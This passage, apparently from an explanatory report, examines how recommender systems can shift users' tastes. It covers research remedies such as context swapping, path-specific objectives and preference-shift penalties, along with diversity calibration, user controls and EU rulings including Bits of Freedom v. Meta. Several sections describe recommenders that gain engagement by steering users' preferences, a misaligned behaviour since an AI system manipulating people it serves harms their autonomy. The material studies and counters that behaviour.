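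A learner must not return to the same users before the outer loop next compares results, so there must be more copies of the learner than steps between comparisons. In the prisoner's dilemma and forecasting tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners with no outer loop. It worked less well with small populations and very frequent comparisons, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

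Swapping did not work in the simulated news feed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later ran the same simulation and offered an explanation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). Changing environments at every step slowed learning, so users' interests drifted less at first. But the variety of users eventually made the learners more accurate, so they showed people their favourite topics more often. Because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw, their interests in the end drifted more than they did without swapping.

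The method also assumes that the copies don't influence one another. A music service could come close to this by dividing its listeners at random. On a social network, people in one group share posts with people in another, so a learner could still benefit from changes it had caused before it moved.

### Ignoring reward gained through changed tastes

Kasirzadeh and Evans explain why most of the remedies researchers had proposed for a related problem, reward tampering, don't help with recommenders. In reward tampering, a system alters its own reward function. A recommender leaves its reward function (one point per click, for example) intact and changes the user instead. Several of the remedies also require that the system's next observations contain no information about the hidden quantity it might tamper with. For a recommender, that quantity is the user's taste, and click data that contained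 no information about taste would be useless.

One remedy that does carry over in principle is for the platform to learn a model of Maya's taste in January, freeze it, and reward the system for how much she would have liked each playlist then. The system would gain nothing by changing her taste, but it would keep choosing playlists to suit her January taste even if she discovered jazz on her own.

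Farquhar and colleagues developed a more general version. They call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to say what value it should have and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, and they give users' preferences as an example. The designer removes the system's incentive to control these preferences instead of trying to define which ones are good.

They identify that reason with a causal influence diagram, which represents decisions, rewards and other variables as points and causes as arrows between them. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use such diagrams to work out which variables an agent may have an incentive to control. In Maya's case, one chain of arrows runs from the playlist straight to her rating. Another runs from the playlist to her taste, and from there to later ratings. The incentive to change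 her taste exists only because of the second chain, so the designer scores each action as if that chain were cut:

score(a) = E[ R( a, S(a, Z(ā)), Z(ā) ) ]

Here a is the action, R is the total reward, Z is the protected variable and S is everything else the action can affect. Z(ā) is the value Maya's taste would have taken if the system had chosen a default action ā. Replacing Z(ā) with Z(a) would give the ordinary objective. Because the path-specific objective uses Z(ā), it counts the reward from playing techno to Maya but not the extra reward from making her a techno fan.

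Designers can estimate Z(ā) in three ways. They can simulate how her taste would develop under a default recommender they trust, which Farquhar and colleagues consider the most principled choice. They can write a rule for how tastes usually change, or they can assume that her taste stays the same. None of these estimates may depend on the action, even indirectly, because that would bring back the incentive.

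With Maya's taste held fixed, Y scores 1.5 and X scores 1.8, so the system plays X even though it plans ahead. If Y earned 0.65 in the first month, it would score 1.95 and the system would play Y instead. As with myopia, the system would then change Maya's taste without an incentive to do so.

In the paper's toy example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the shortcut. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the shortcut for a reward of 10, while the path-specific agent goes the long way for a reward of 1. But if the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the shortcut. It also does this if it pushed the person by mistake, which the researchers tested by making one move in ten random.

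It is often useful for a recommender system to adapt when a user's tastes change. If Maya has come to love techno at a club, her music service should play more of it. But a service that updates its record of her taste each month will also adapt to changes that its own earlier playlists caused. If each playlist accidentally shifts her taste a little, the changes could add up over a year, because each month's playlists start from her already altered taste.

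Farquhar and colleagues tried all three estimates in the simulated news feed, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They changed the score that the outer loop used to compare recommenders. Depending on the estimate, a recommender got credit for the clicks it would have received if users' interests had stayed the same, had changed by a simple rule, or had developed under random recommendations. All three versions reduced the drift in interests, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer.

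Even random recommendations caused some drift in this simulation, because users always became more interested in what they saw. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already withstand influences from many directions, but tastes in music may well be less stable.

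### Estimating and penalising the shift

A penalty can also reduce accidental changes, because it depends on how far tastes move, not why. To apply one, a designer has to know before releasing a recommender how it would change its users. In a 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users to predict these changes from records of what people had seen and chosen.

Like the retrieval models in many feeds, it represents a person's taste and each item as lists of numbers, here u and x. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to that person, written x·u. People tend to choose items with a higher value, following a formula that the designer has to specify in advance:

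P(choose x) ∝ (share of x in what the system offers) · exp(β · x·u)

A higher β means people choose more consistently. Since nobody can observe u, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate each person's next taste, used this formula to turn the estimate into a predicted choice, and corrected the network when the prediction was wrong. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they simulated a choice with the model, added it to the person's history, and repeated the process for as many steps as they needed. A similar procedure works backwards from later behaviour to estimate a person's original taste, then simulates how that taste would have developed under a different recommender.

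The penalty compares the simulated tastes with two baselines, neither of them a reliable standard for harm: the person's initial taste, and the taste they would have developed with random recommendations. The distance from a baseline is

D = Σ E[ x·u − x·u_safe ]

where u is the person's actual taste, u_safe is the baseline taste, and the sum runs over time. It measures how much more the chosen items are worth to the changed person than they would have been to the baseline person. In Maya's case, D is 0.8. Subtracting the full distance would leave a score of 1.5 for Y, the same as the path-specific objective with a fixed taste. Carroll and colleagues instead gave equal weight to the items' value under the actual taste, the initial taste and the taste under random recommendations, which amounts to subtracting a third of each distance.

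Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. The users started near 130 degrees, and with random recommendations most of them drifted towards 80. Users near 270 degrees chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. They set up the simulation so that steering users there would increase engagement, and both unpenalised systems did so. The table gives the average value of the items users chose, judged by three versions of their taste.

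| Recommender | Actual taste | Initial taste | Taste under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised planning system got the most engagement, but with items that users would earlier have found worthless. Adding the penalty kept users' tastes much closer to both baselines but cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight. A platform would probably find it more serious, but one that now uses a myopic system would lose less, because the penalised system's engagement was only 8% lower than the myopic system's.

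The sums exaggerate the success somewhat, because the penalised systems were designed to maximise them. The separate columns are better evidence, and they also show that the penalty worked better with planning than without it. A myopic system considers only the shift at the current step, but a recommendation may not change someone's taste until later. De Pasquale and colleagues similarly argue that a fairness rule for recommenders can fail if it applies to each step separately, because the feedback loop keeps bringing the problem back. A designer who relies on a penalty therefore has a reason to keep the planning that the other remedy would remove.

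### What blocks deployment

Preferences can't be observed directly, and different tastes can lead to the same choices, so Carroll and colleagues had to assume that they knew how people choose among items. When they gave their model a somewhat wrong formula for those choices, its estimates remained close to the best possible ones, and its prediction errors gave some indication of the mistake. Half of the 10,000 simulated histories used for training came from a recommender that offered an unbiased mixture of items 80% of the time, whereas real logs come mostly from personalised feeds. A platform would therefore first have to give some users near-random recommendations for long enough to see how their tastes develop.

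Path-specific objectives also require a quantity that, over more than one step, even a perfect experiment can't measure without further assumptions. The platform would have to know how Maya would rate a techno playlist in March if she had heard techno for two months and still had January's taste. It can't observe her in that state, so it has to get the answer from a simulation or from an assumption about how people work. Somebody also has to decide what to protect. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the service, reasoning that a recommender may earn loyalty by being good. A regulator worried about compulsive use might want to protect loyalty too.

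How well the penalty works depends on how accurate the user model is. In one test, Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders entirely on choices simulated by the learned model, then checked the results against the true behaviour of their artificial users. The penalised system did almost as well as before, with a sum of 15.52. But the model scored the unpenalised planning system at 7.17, when its true score was 3.36. The model ranked the two systems correctly but greatly understated the damage done by the worse one. An auditor could use such a model to compare designs, but not to certify that a particular shift is small. Errors about small groups matter most, because a system could learn to target the most susceptible 2% of users, and the model may have the least data on them.

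A firm's own testing can also restore an incentive to steer users that the design had removed. Suppose the firm compares a ranker that plays X with one that plays Y, and neither plans ahead. In a one-month test, X scores 0.6 and Y scores 0.5, but in a three-month test, X scores 1.8 and Y scores 2.3. If the firm keeps running three-month tests, modifying the winner each time, the sequence of tests acts as an optimiser with a three-month horizon.

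Shorter tests would weaken this pressure, but they could favour a feed that does worse in the long run, as at YouTube and Facebook. They can also still reward steering. If the same people get Y in one test after another, they will already have shifted towards techno when a new one-month test begins, and Y will win it. Assigning people to new groups before every test would remove that advantage, for much the same reason that context swapping does.

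It might be better to run long tests without letting users whose tastes have changed during the test decide the winner. After three months, the firm could play both systems' recommendations to new listeners whose tastes resemble Maya's in January. If they rated Y's techno playlist 0.5 and X's varied one 0.6, X would win, even though people who had spent three months with Y rated the techno playlist 0.9. This would be a rough, practical version of a path-specific score that doesn't require a model of how tastes change. It would count against music that people learn to love slowly, so the firm would still need to ask whether listeners were glad their tastes had changed.

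## Keeping variety in the feed

A feed can narrow what Maya hears even if the system is not rewarded for changing her taste, because it can simply keep favouring what she already plays most. The most direct remedy is to require the list to include more than one kind of item, even when the predictions favour only one. Such rules control what people are shown, but whether they also protect what people choose and care about depends on how people respond to the extra variety.

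### How a small interest grows

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, separated two processes that are easy to confuse. The system may offer only a limited range of items, which they call a filter bubble. Seeing the same kind of item again and again may also strengthen or weaken a person's interest in it, which they call an echo chamber. In their simplest model, interest in an item changes each time the item appears:

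μ(t+1) = (1 + k) · μ(t) + b

Here μ is the person's interest, with negative values for dislike, k is how strongly the current level of interest affects its next change, and b is a constant amount added at each appearance. If k is 0.1 and b is 0, an interest of 0.1 grows to 0.26 after ten appearances and to 11.7 after fifty, and a mild dislike deepens just as fast. If k is −0.1 and b is 0.05, interest settles at 0.5 wherever it started. The loop therefore amplifies small interests only in people who respond in the first way, and nobody can observe k directly.

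Jiang and colleagues prove that a user's interest in an item becomes extreme if the system never stops showing it. This holds for a wide class of self-reinforcing responses, including ones with an element of chance. The ranking can only slow the process unless it limits how often each item appears.

In one simulation study, a single user saw five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 rounds. With four of the five recommenders tested, both the items served and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five items. The fifth recommender picked items at random, but even that slowly pushed the user's interests towards extremes.

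Exploration, which means showing items that the system doesn't currently rank highest, helped only under certain conditions. A little random noise made the drift worse for a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly, because it uncovered items whose appeal grew faster than that of the existing favourites. More noise slowed the drift, but the drift stopped or nearly stopped only when the pool of items kept growing and the recommender showed the new ones. Slow growth was enough for a recommender that always tried new items first, while one that explored less needed steady growth. Under recommenders that never explored, the drift continued at every growth rate tested. A music service gets new songs every day but very few new genres, so this remedy is better at preventing an obsession with one song than with one genre.

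Later simulations suggest a weaker loop with more varied results. Over the two years that Barlacchi and colleagues simulated, demand became more concentrated on popular items, but the increase kept slowing and the concentration seemed to approach a ceiling. The choice of algorithm mattered a great deal. With three of the eight algorithms, the average overlap between Amazon customers' purchases was more than twice as high when customers relied fully on recommendations as when they didn't use them. On Last.fm the largest increase was about 15%, and one algorithm slightly reduced the overlap.

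### Rules for the mix

The oldest kind of rule penalises similarity within a list. The system builds the list one item at a time and scores each candidate by

(1 − λ) · (predicted relevance) − λ · (similarity to the items already chosen)

Suppose Maya's list already has one techno track. A second techno track has a predicted relevance of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first, while a folk song has a predicted relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1. With λ at 0.2, the techno track scores higher, 0.50 to 0.46. Raising λ to 0.3 puts the folk song ahead, 0.39 to 0.33. The penalty doesn't guarantee variety, because a large enough gap in predicted relevance will always overcome it.

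A minimum share for each topic guarantees some variety, and an auditor can check it by counting. But one quota for everybody will give some people too much of a topic and others too little. A limit on consecutive similar items is even simpler. If the service never plays more than two techno tracks in a row, at least about a third of a long session must be something else. However, the limit doesn't control what fills the gaps, which could be the same pop song every time. TikTok spaces out similar videos in a comparable way, though the European Commission has criticised how it does so.

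Platforms can also reserve some slots for exploration, but they have a reason to drop it because many of the trial items will fail. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a method that Spotify used to find podcasts with lasting appeal sooner. Spotify tested the method on hundreds of millions of users for two months and then adopted it. The tested version left out purposeful exploration, which "was not a priority for our test partners".

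### Matching a person's range of interests

Calibration sets the share of each kind of item separately for each person. Steck (2018), working at Netflix, argues in *Calibrated Recommendations* that if a viewer has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films, about 30% of their recommendations should be action films.

A system trained for accuracy may offer no action films to a viewer who chooses romance 70% of the time and action 30%. If it has data only on the viewer's genre preferences, predicting romance every time will be right 70% of the time, while predicting the two genres in proportion will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%). Adding data on individual films may not help. Using data from MovieLens, a film-rating site, Steck found that the top film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth. Since this viewer is 2.33 times as likely to choose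 romance as action, the tenth romance is still more likely to be played than the top action film. De Pasquale and colleagues make the more general point that small differences in score can produce large differences in visibility even when every prediction is correct.

Steck measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions:

C = Σ p(g) · ln( p(g) / q̃(g) ), where q̃(g) = 0.99 · q(g) + 0.01 · p(g)

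p(g) is the share of genre g in the person's history, q(g) is its share in the feed, and the sum runs over all genres. Mixing in 1% of the history, known as smoothing, keeps the result finite when a genre is missing. For a feed with only romance, q̃ is 0.997 for romance and 0.003 for action, so C is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.997) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.003), or about −0.25 + 1.38 = 1.13.

| Feed (romance to action) | Divergence from a 70/30 history |
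|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 1.13 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.15 |
| 80 to 20 | 0.03 |
| 70 to 30 | 0 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.08 |

Including one action film in a list of ten removes most of the divergence. The measure is therefore very good at detecting an interest that has vanished, but it gives a fairly small penalty when an interest has shrunk by a third, so an auditor should ask for the genre shares as well as the score.

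Steck's method calibrates a list by picking the items that maximise (1 − λ) times their predicted scores minus λ times C. Steck tested it on the records of about 140,000 MovieLens users. In the table, recall is the share of a user's held-out films that appeared in the list.

| λ | Recall, top 10 | Divergence, top 10 | Recall, top 50 | Divergence, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
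| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.463 | 0.092 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

Moderate calibration (λ = 0.5) reduces divergence in the top ten by about 60% and recall by only 5%, whereas near-perfect calibration of a short list reduces recall by more than half. Steck suggests leaving the first few items almost alone and calibrating more strongly further down. This makes sense on a page that people scroll through but would do little for someone who plays only three songs from a playlist.

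Very small interests are still hard to represent in short lists. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey with the same short title as Steck's paper, notes that adding one item from a rare genre can immediately over-represent it, so the system may leave the genre out. Smoothing helps, but not always. If folk makes up 1% of Maya's history, a list of ten songs diverges less from that history with no folk (0.04) than with one folk song (0.07). For folk to appear occasionally, the service would have to calibrate over weeks of listening.

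### When the history is already narrow

Calibration compares a feed with the person's history, which the recommender helped to shape. Suppose that by December 95% of Maya's listening is techno and 5% is folk. A feed of only techno now has a divergence of 0.18, while a feed with 30% folk has 0.20. By this measure, bringing back some of her old range is slightly worse than removing folk altogether.

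Calibration can also let a person's range of interests shrink, even when the feed matches its target exactly. Suppose Maya's playlists start at 70% techno and 30% folk, and each month the service matches them to the mix she played the month before. She plays all the techno but skips one folk song in ten. Folk falls to 27.8% of her listening in the first month, and that becomes the next month's target. After a year, folk is down to about 11%.

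Steck saw part of this problem. He warns that calibrated recommendations may keep people in their filter bubbles, and he recommends mixing the history with a second distribution that gives every genre some weight:

target(g) = β · p₀(g) + (1 − β) · p(g)

With β at 0.2 and p₀ weighting the two genres equally, Maya's 95/5 history would give a target of 86/14. If the service had used this rule from January, folk would have risen towards 40% of the feed despite the skipping. This would have kept folk from shrinking but given her more of it than she ever asked for. Steck also suggests using the average taste of all users as p₀, but that would pull everyone towards the same mix and could make the population less varied.

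A service could instead calibrate to an older history, or to the songs Maya looked up herself. But with an older history, it can keep recommending music she has outgrown. There is no general rule for how far back to look. Lin, Mansoury and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Static Calibration*, found that the effect of changing preferences on calibration depends on the kind of data.

In March 2025, Spotify adopted an algorithm that learns what mix of content types, such as music and podcasts, to recommend on its homepage. The algorithm, called a contextual bandit, tries different options and learns which works best in which situation, so it can adapt to someone who wants podcasts on the way to work and music at the gym. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) reports a live test comparing this approach with a mix based on each user's last 90 days. The learned mix led to more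 streams per recommendation shown, more people starting a stream from the homepage, and more minutes of listening overall. But if a platform chooses the mix by people's immediate responses, the mix depends on the same signals it was supposed to restrain, and a listener who skips some folk songs may stop getting folk recommendations sooner.

### Drawing variety from friends

Variety can also come from the opinions of people in a user's social circle. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) simulated a recommender that aims at the circle's average opinion instead of the user's own. A setting, d, determines the size of the circle. At d = 0 it contains only the user, at d = 1 it adds the people who influence the user directly, and at d = 2 it adds the people who influence those people.

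The simulation had 600 users and 50 creators, with opinions on two topics. Users' opinions moved towards what they watched and towards their friends' opinions, while creators adapted to their audiences. At d = 0, users gathered into distinct clusters around creators. At d = 3, clustering dropped sharply and satisfaction stayed high. At d = 6, the clusters were also weaker than at d = 0, but satisfaction fell a lot. Clustering was also weaker when users had an average of 21 connections instead of 11, even with the ordinary recommender, and fewer clusters formed when each user could choose from more creators.

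Schüepp and colleagues also ran the model on the friendship network of 4,039 real Facebook users, but they invented the opinions for that too, so none of these results are evidence of how people would react. "Satisfaction" in the model means only that the content is close to the user's opinion, so variety lowers it by definition. The best setting would probably also be different on a real platform. Three steps through a network of 600 people reach a limited circle, but where people have hundreds of friends, three steps could reach millions.

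The clustering measure compares how close people are to their own group with how far they are from the next one. It improves when opinions spread out evenly, but it can also improve when everyone moves to the middle, so it can miss value narrowing. Since this recommender pulls people towards an average, an auditor would need to check the spread of opinions as well as the clusters.

The study does have one advantage over most work on variety, in that it doesn't treat creators as fixed. This matters because a quota for folk music achieves little if folk musicians start to sound like techno. Schüepp and colleagues cite a model by Tao Lin and colleagues in which creators adapt to their audiences and standard diversity rules fail to prevent polarisation.

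### Relevance, skipping and opposing views

The most common objection to all these rules is that they replace items people want with items they want less. Steck's loss of recall supports this objection, but recall counts every hit equally, and someone looking for a film tonight needs only one. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) reworks Steck's example on that basis. In its version, the viewer wants romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3. A film in the wrong genre is worth nothing. A film in the right genre has a random value drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so a few films are much better than the rest.

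| List of ten | Expected value of all ten films | Expected value of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 romance | 7.0 | 2.05 |
| 7 romance, 3 action | 5.8 | 2.37 |
| 5 romance, 5 action | 5.0 | 2.28 |

The calibrated list would be 17% worse than the all-romance list if the viewer watched everything, but if she watches only the best film for her mood, it is 15% better and beats every other split. So part of the apparent conflict comes from how engineers score a list. The argument is strongest for films, where people choose one from a page, and weaker for an automatic playlist, where Maya hears every song.

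Accuracy and breadth don't always conflict in real data either. Barlacchi and colleagues compared algorithms on Amazon purchases and found that the most accurate one also recommended the widest range of products, about 71% of the catalogue, while a less accurate one recommended under 2%. On Last.fm, however, the least accurate algorithm recommended the widest range. These figures cover recommendations to all users combined, so they don't show how varied any one person's list was.

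Users may also skip the items added for variety. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a user who sees an item and doesn't click on it can lose interest in it. A user whose interest is −1 clicks only 27% of the time, so for an item whose appeal grows with clicks, each further appearance lowers the user's interest on average. A quota that kept folk in a reluctant listener's feed could therefore destroy the interest it was meant to protect. A better rule would be to recommend the best folk songs at times when she has played folk before, and to recommend folk less for a while after repeated skips, without dropping it permanently.

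Explaining recommendations may help too. In *User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations*, a study with real users, Alves, Jannach and colleagues (2024) found that calibration had no measurable effect on how fair people thought their recommendations were unless the system explained what it was doing. They also had trouble finding suitable settings for calibration. With a label such as "because you used to play folk", Maya would at least know why the song is there and have a chance to object.

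One worry is that showing people opposing political views will harden their opinions. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Flaxman, Goel and Rao that linked online services to both greater political polarisation and more exposure to the side people prefer less. They consider this consistent with their model, in which interests can become extreme despite some random exploration. But the correlation can't show that the exposure caused the polarisation. In experiments by Piccardi and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues, hostile posts made people colder towards the other party, but credible news from varied sources did not. Designers can therefore add unfamiliar subjects and civil disagreement without adding the angriest posts from the other side.

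The hardest objection to answer is that varied items may all express the same values. A feed could alternate between cooking, fitness, travel and home decoration and satisfy every quota, while its posts present all four as ways to impress other people. Steck's method allows a separate calibration term for each way of categorizing items, such as by genre, subgenre or language. A platform could add one for the values that posts express, using language-model ratings like those in the re-ranking system by Kolluri and colleagues. The platform would then have to decide which values the feed should include, and could still be wrong about what a video means to the person watching it. None of the tests above measured whether a more varied feed led people to care about more things.

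## Giving users control and setting the default

The measures described so far leave the platform to decide how much folk music Maya hears. User controls would let her decide, and that would also count in favour of any change in her taste under Ammann's test. A control helps only if people can find it and if using it has a lasting effect on the feed. Many people never open their settings, so the default often matters more than the control.

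### What each control changes

Controls act on different parts of a recommender, which limits what each of them can correct.

| Control | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" button | Adds a negative signal to the predictions for similar items | The weights on viewing time and other engagement signals |
| Topic settings | Remove items with a certain label, or raise or lower their scores | Items with the wrong label, and the range within a topic |
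| Profile reset | Deletes some or all of the history behind the predictions | The user's habits and, usually, the accounts they follow |
| Written instructions | A language model turns a sentence into rules for scoring or blocking items | Often the pool of items the platform sends |
| Third-party feed | Replaces the platform's ranking with somebody else's | Limits on the posts and data the platform shares |
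| Non-profiling feed | Orders items without a profile of the user | The user's follows, and the pull of whatever is popular |

A reset clears what the service has inferred about Maya but leaves her tastes unchanged. If she resets her profile in December, the service has to start again from popular music. She may play the techno she finds there, and within weeks the predictions could look much as they did before. A reset would help her more if the service had misjudged her, or if she wanted to change and the old predictions were making that harder.

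Third-party feeds let people choose a ranking separately from a platform. On Bluesky, a social network, anyone can publish a feed that others can subscribe to. The browser extensions in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* also used outside rankings, but without the platforms' cooperation. An outside provider may have no reason to keep people on the platform longer, although one funded by advertising would have much the same incentives as the platform.

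Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer for each recommender system at least one option that does not use profiling. CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* explains that, under Article 27(3), users must be able to select and change their preferred option directly and easily on the screen where the platform orders the content. Article 38 doesn't specify what should replace the profile. A platform could comply by showing the newest posts first or by showing everyone the most popular videos. Showing everyone the same popular videos could widen what one person sees while making the whole population's viewing more alike.

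Most of these controls are also better at removing things than at adding them. If Maya presses "not interested" whenever a pop song annoys her, she is using the control as intended, but her playlist gets narrower. To get her old range back, she needs a control that lets her request music, such as by setting a minimum share of folk or asking for artists she hasn't heard.

### Whether the buttons work

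Mozilla tested YouTube's user controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), using data from about 22,700 volunteers who installed its browser extension. It compared people whose rejections were sent to YouTube with a control group whose rejections were not. "Not interested" prevented about 11% of unwanted recommendations, "dislike" about 12%, removing a video from the watch history 29%, and "don't recommend channel" 43%. YouTube replied that it deliberately doesn't let its controls filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. This reply has some merit, since a button that worked perfectly could narrow a feed very quickly, but it doesn't explain why someone who has rejected a video should keep getting close copies of it.

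These numbers describe YouTube in 2022. More recent evidence comes from the European Commission's investigation of TikTok, which Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* summarises. The Commission's preliminary view is that the "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something. TikTok can still contest this view.

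Suppose a feed scores each video by the share of it the user will probably watch, and subtracts 0.2 if she has pressed a button to reject that kind of video. A dieting video with a predicted share of 0.8 then scores 0.6 and still ranks above a cooking video at 0.5. If she lingers on it, perhaps because it upsets her, the prediction rises and the next dieting video scores higher. The button lowers these scores, but she would never notice its effect. An auditor should therefore test whether pressing the button changes the order of the feed, and by how much, for a user who keeps watching what she has rejected.

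### Telling the feed what to do in words

Language models let users describe what they want in a sentence instead of pressing a button. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that filters posts according to rules the user writes. Each rule has a plain-language description, a weight between −1 (block) and 1 (welcome), and a setting for whether it applies to text, images or both. The user sees a draft of the rule before it takes effect. If the filter wrongly blocks a post, the user can appeal, and a model then proposes an exception, for instance for satire.

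Earlier filters of this kind often applied users' requests too broadly. In one of the paper's examples, a user dislikes the anxiety that technology marketing causes, and the filter blocks an educational post about how a technology developed. Zhang and colleagues divide the work among several models with narrow tasks. One describes the image, and another decides whether a rule applies, using only facts in the post. They tested the system on 473 deliberately confusing posts from two Chinese platforms, Xiaohongshu and Zhihu. It wrongly blocked 74.3% fewer posts than a text-only filter. The two experts who labelled the posts agreed on only about 79% of them, so even people often can't tell what somebody else's rule should cover.

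Nineteen people then used the extension for seven days. They saw less low-quality content and reported feeling more in control. These results are encouraging for a prototype, but the study was too small and short to show whether people would maintain their rules for a year or how the rules would affect their range of interests.

Two details of the filter's design affect whether it narrows what people value. It works only on posts the platform has already chosen, so it can block techno but can't add folk music that the platform left out. It also stars the posts that best match the user's profile, to reassure people that they aren't missing anything, and this draws attention to interests already in the profile.

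The extension also lets users drag a slider to make a topic more or less important. Zhang and colleagues call this control persistent, but each adjustment loses 35% of its strength at every update so that a passing mood won't distort the profile for good. If Maya raised folk by 0.5, the boost would fall to about 0.21 after two updates and 0.06 after five. This decay is defensible for moods, but if Maya had made a considered decision to hear more folk, she would have to keep repeating the adjustment.

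### Bits of Freedom against Meta

A Dutch court has ruled in a dispute over whether people on Facebook and Instagram should be able to choose a feed without profiling and keep it. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, asked Meta to allow this. Meta refused, and talks failed, so the group asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order. According to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026), the group argued in the run-up to a national election that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they are seeing and why.

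The court ruled on 2 October 2025 that parts of both apps broke the DSA. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it found that the setting was not directly and easily accessible in the Android app, in the reels (short videos) section of Instagram, or on Facebook's homepage and reels section. The apps also switched users back to the profiled feed whenever they changed sections or closed and reopened the app. The court held that this reset was a prohibited dark pattern, a design that works against users' choices. EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* quotes the judge as calling Meta's design "a significant disruption of the autonomy of Facebook and Instagram users".

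Meta had two weeks to change the apps or face penalties of up to €5 million. It appealed, and the appeal court extended the deadline to the end of 2025. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) dates the changes for Dutch users to January 2026. Just before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew almost all its objections. A Bits of Freedom spokesperson told the news agency ANP that Meta no longer disputed its duty to offer alternative feeds and remember people's choices.

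On 10 March 2026 the appeal court upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, because the earlier maximum had not made Meta comply fully. The remaining dispute was mostly about urgency and penalties, according to Blik op nieuws' *Dwangsommen voor Meta tot 10 miljoen euro voor aanpassing Facebook en Instagram*, so the judgment clarifies the DSA less than upholding the order might suggest. Meta still disagreed with the original ruling and announced full proceedings on the merits. It has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, as Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reports.

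Bits of Freedom spent months checking whether Meta had obeyed. Meta introduced the changes in phases, and two months after many users had received them, at least 4% still had the old interface. Meta was also showing different versions to different groups of users to see which worked best, so Bits of Freedom's testers often couldn't tell whether they were seeing an experiment, a bug or a breach of the order. By August 2026 Bits of Freedom thought Meta appeared to comply with all the orders, though the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time.

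An auditor with only a few test accounts could easily have missed the problem. If 4% of accounts have the old interface, ten randomly chosen accounts have a 66% chance of including none of them. The auditor would need 74 accounts for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

### How many people choose a feed without profiling

According to press reports, 0.2% of TikTok users choose the non-profiling feed. The figure does not appear in the European Commission's short notice of its TikTok findings, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, and it deserves little weight without an original source. It isn't clear who counted, over what period, or whether "choose" means trying the feed once or staying with it.

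Even an accurate figure of 0.2% wouldn't show that almost everybody prefers profiling. If 10% of users wanted a feed without it, a fifth of them found the setting, and a tenth of those who found it kept using it, uptake would be 0.2%. Uptake this low could come from a lack of interest, a hidden menu, a setting that resets itself, or an alternative feed so poor that people give up on it. The remedy depends on the cause, and only a lack of interest would justify changing nothing.

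On X, by contrast, roughly a quarter of the participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had been using the chronological feed before the study began. These volunteers may not be typical, and a feed of accounts they chose themselves is more appealing than a generic list of popular videos. X also shows its two feeds as neighbouring tabs at the top of the screen, and the ease of switching probably explains part of the difference. Researchers could test this on the Dutch apps if Meta publishes how many people switched after January 2026 and how many stayed.

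### The off switch in the Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a broader set of switches in the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. The act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and cover any business that sells to consumers, including services far too small to fall under the DSA's rules on very large platforms. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the act and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal about minors, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

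Article 17 deals with addictive design. Infobae's *La Unión Europea propuso que los usuarios puedan apagar el desplazamiento infinito* (2026) lists four features that users would be able to switch off, one at a time or all together:

- autoplay without effective pauses
- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity
- rewards or penalties that depend on how often someone uses the service
- insistent messages from a chatbot that simulates a personal relationship

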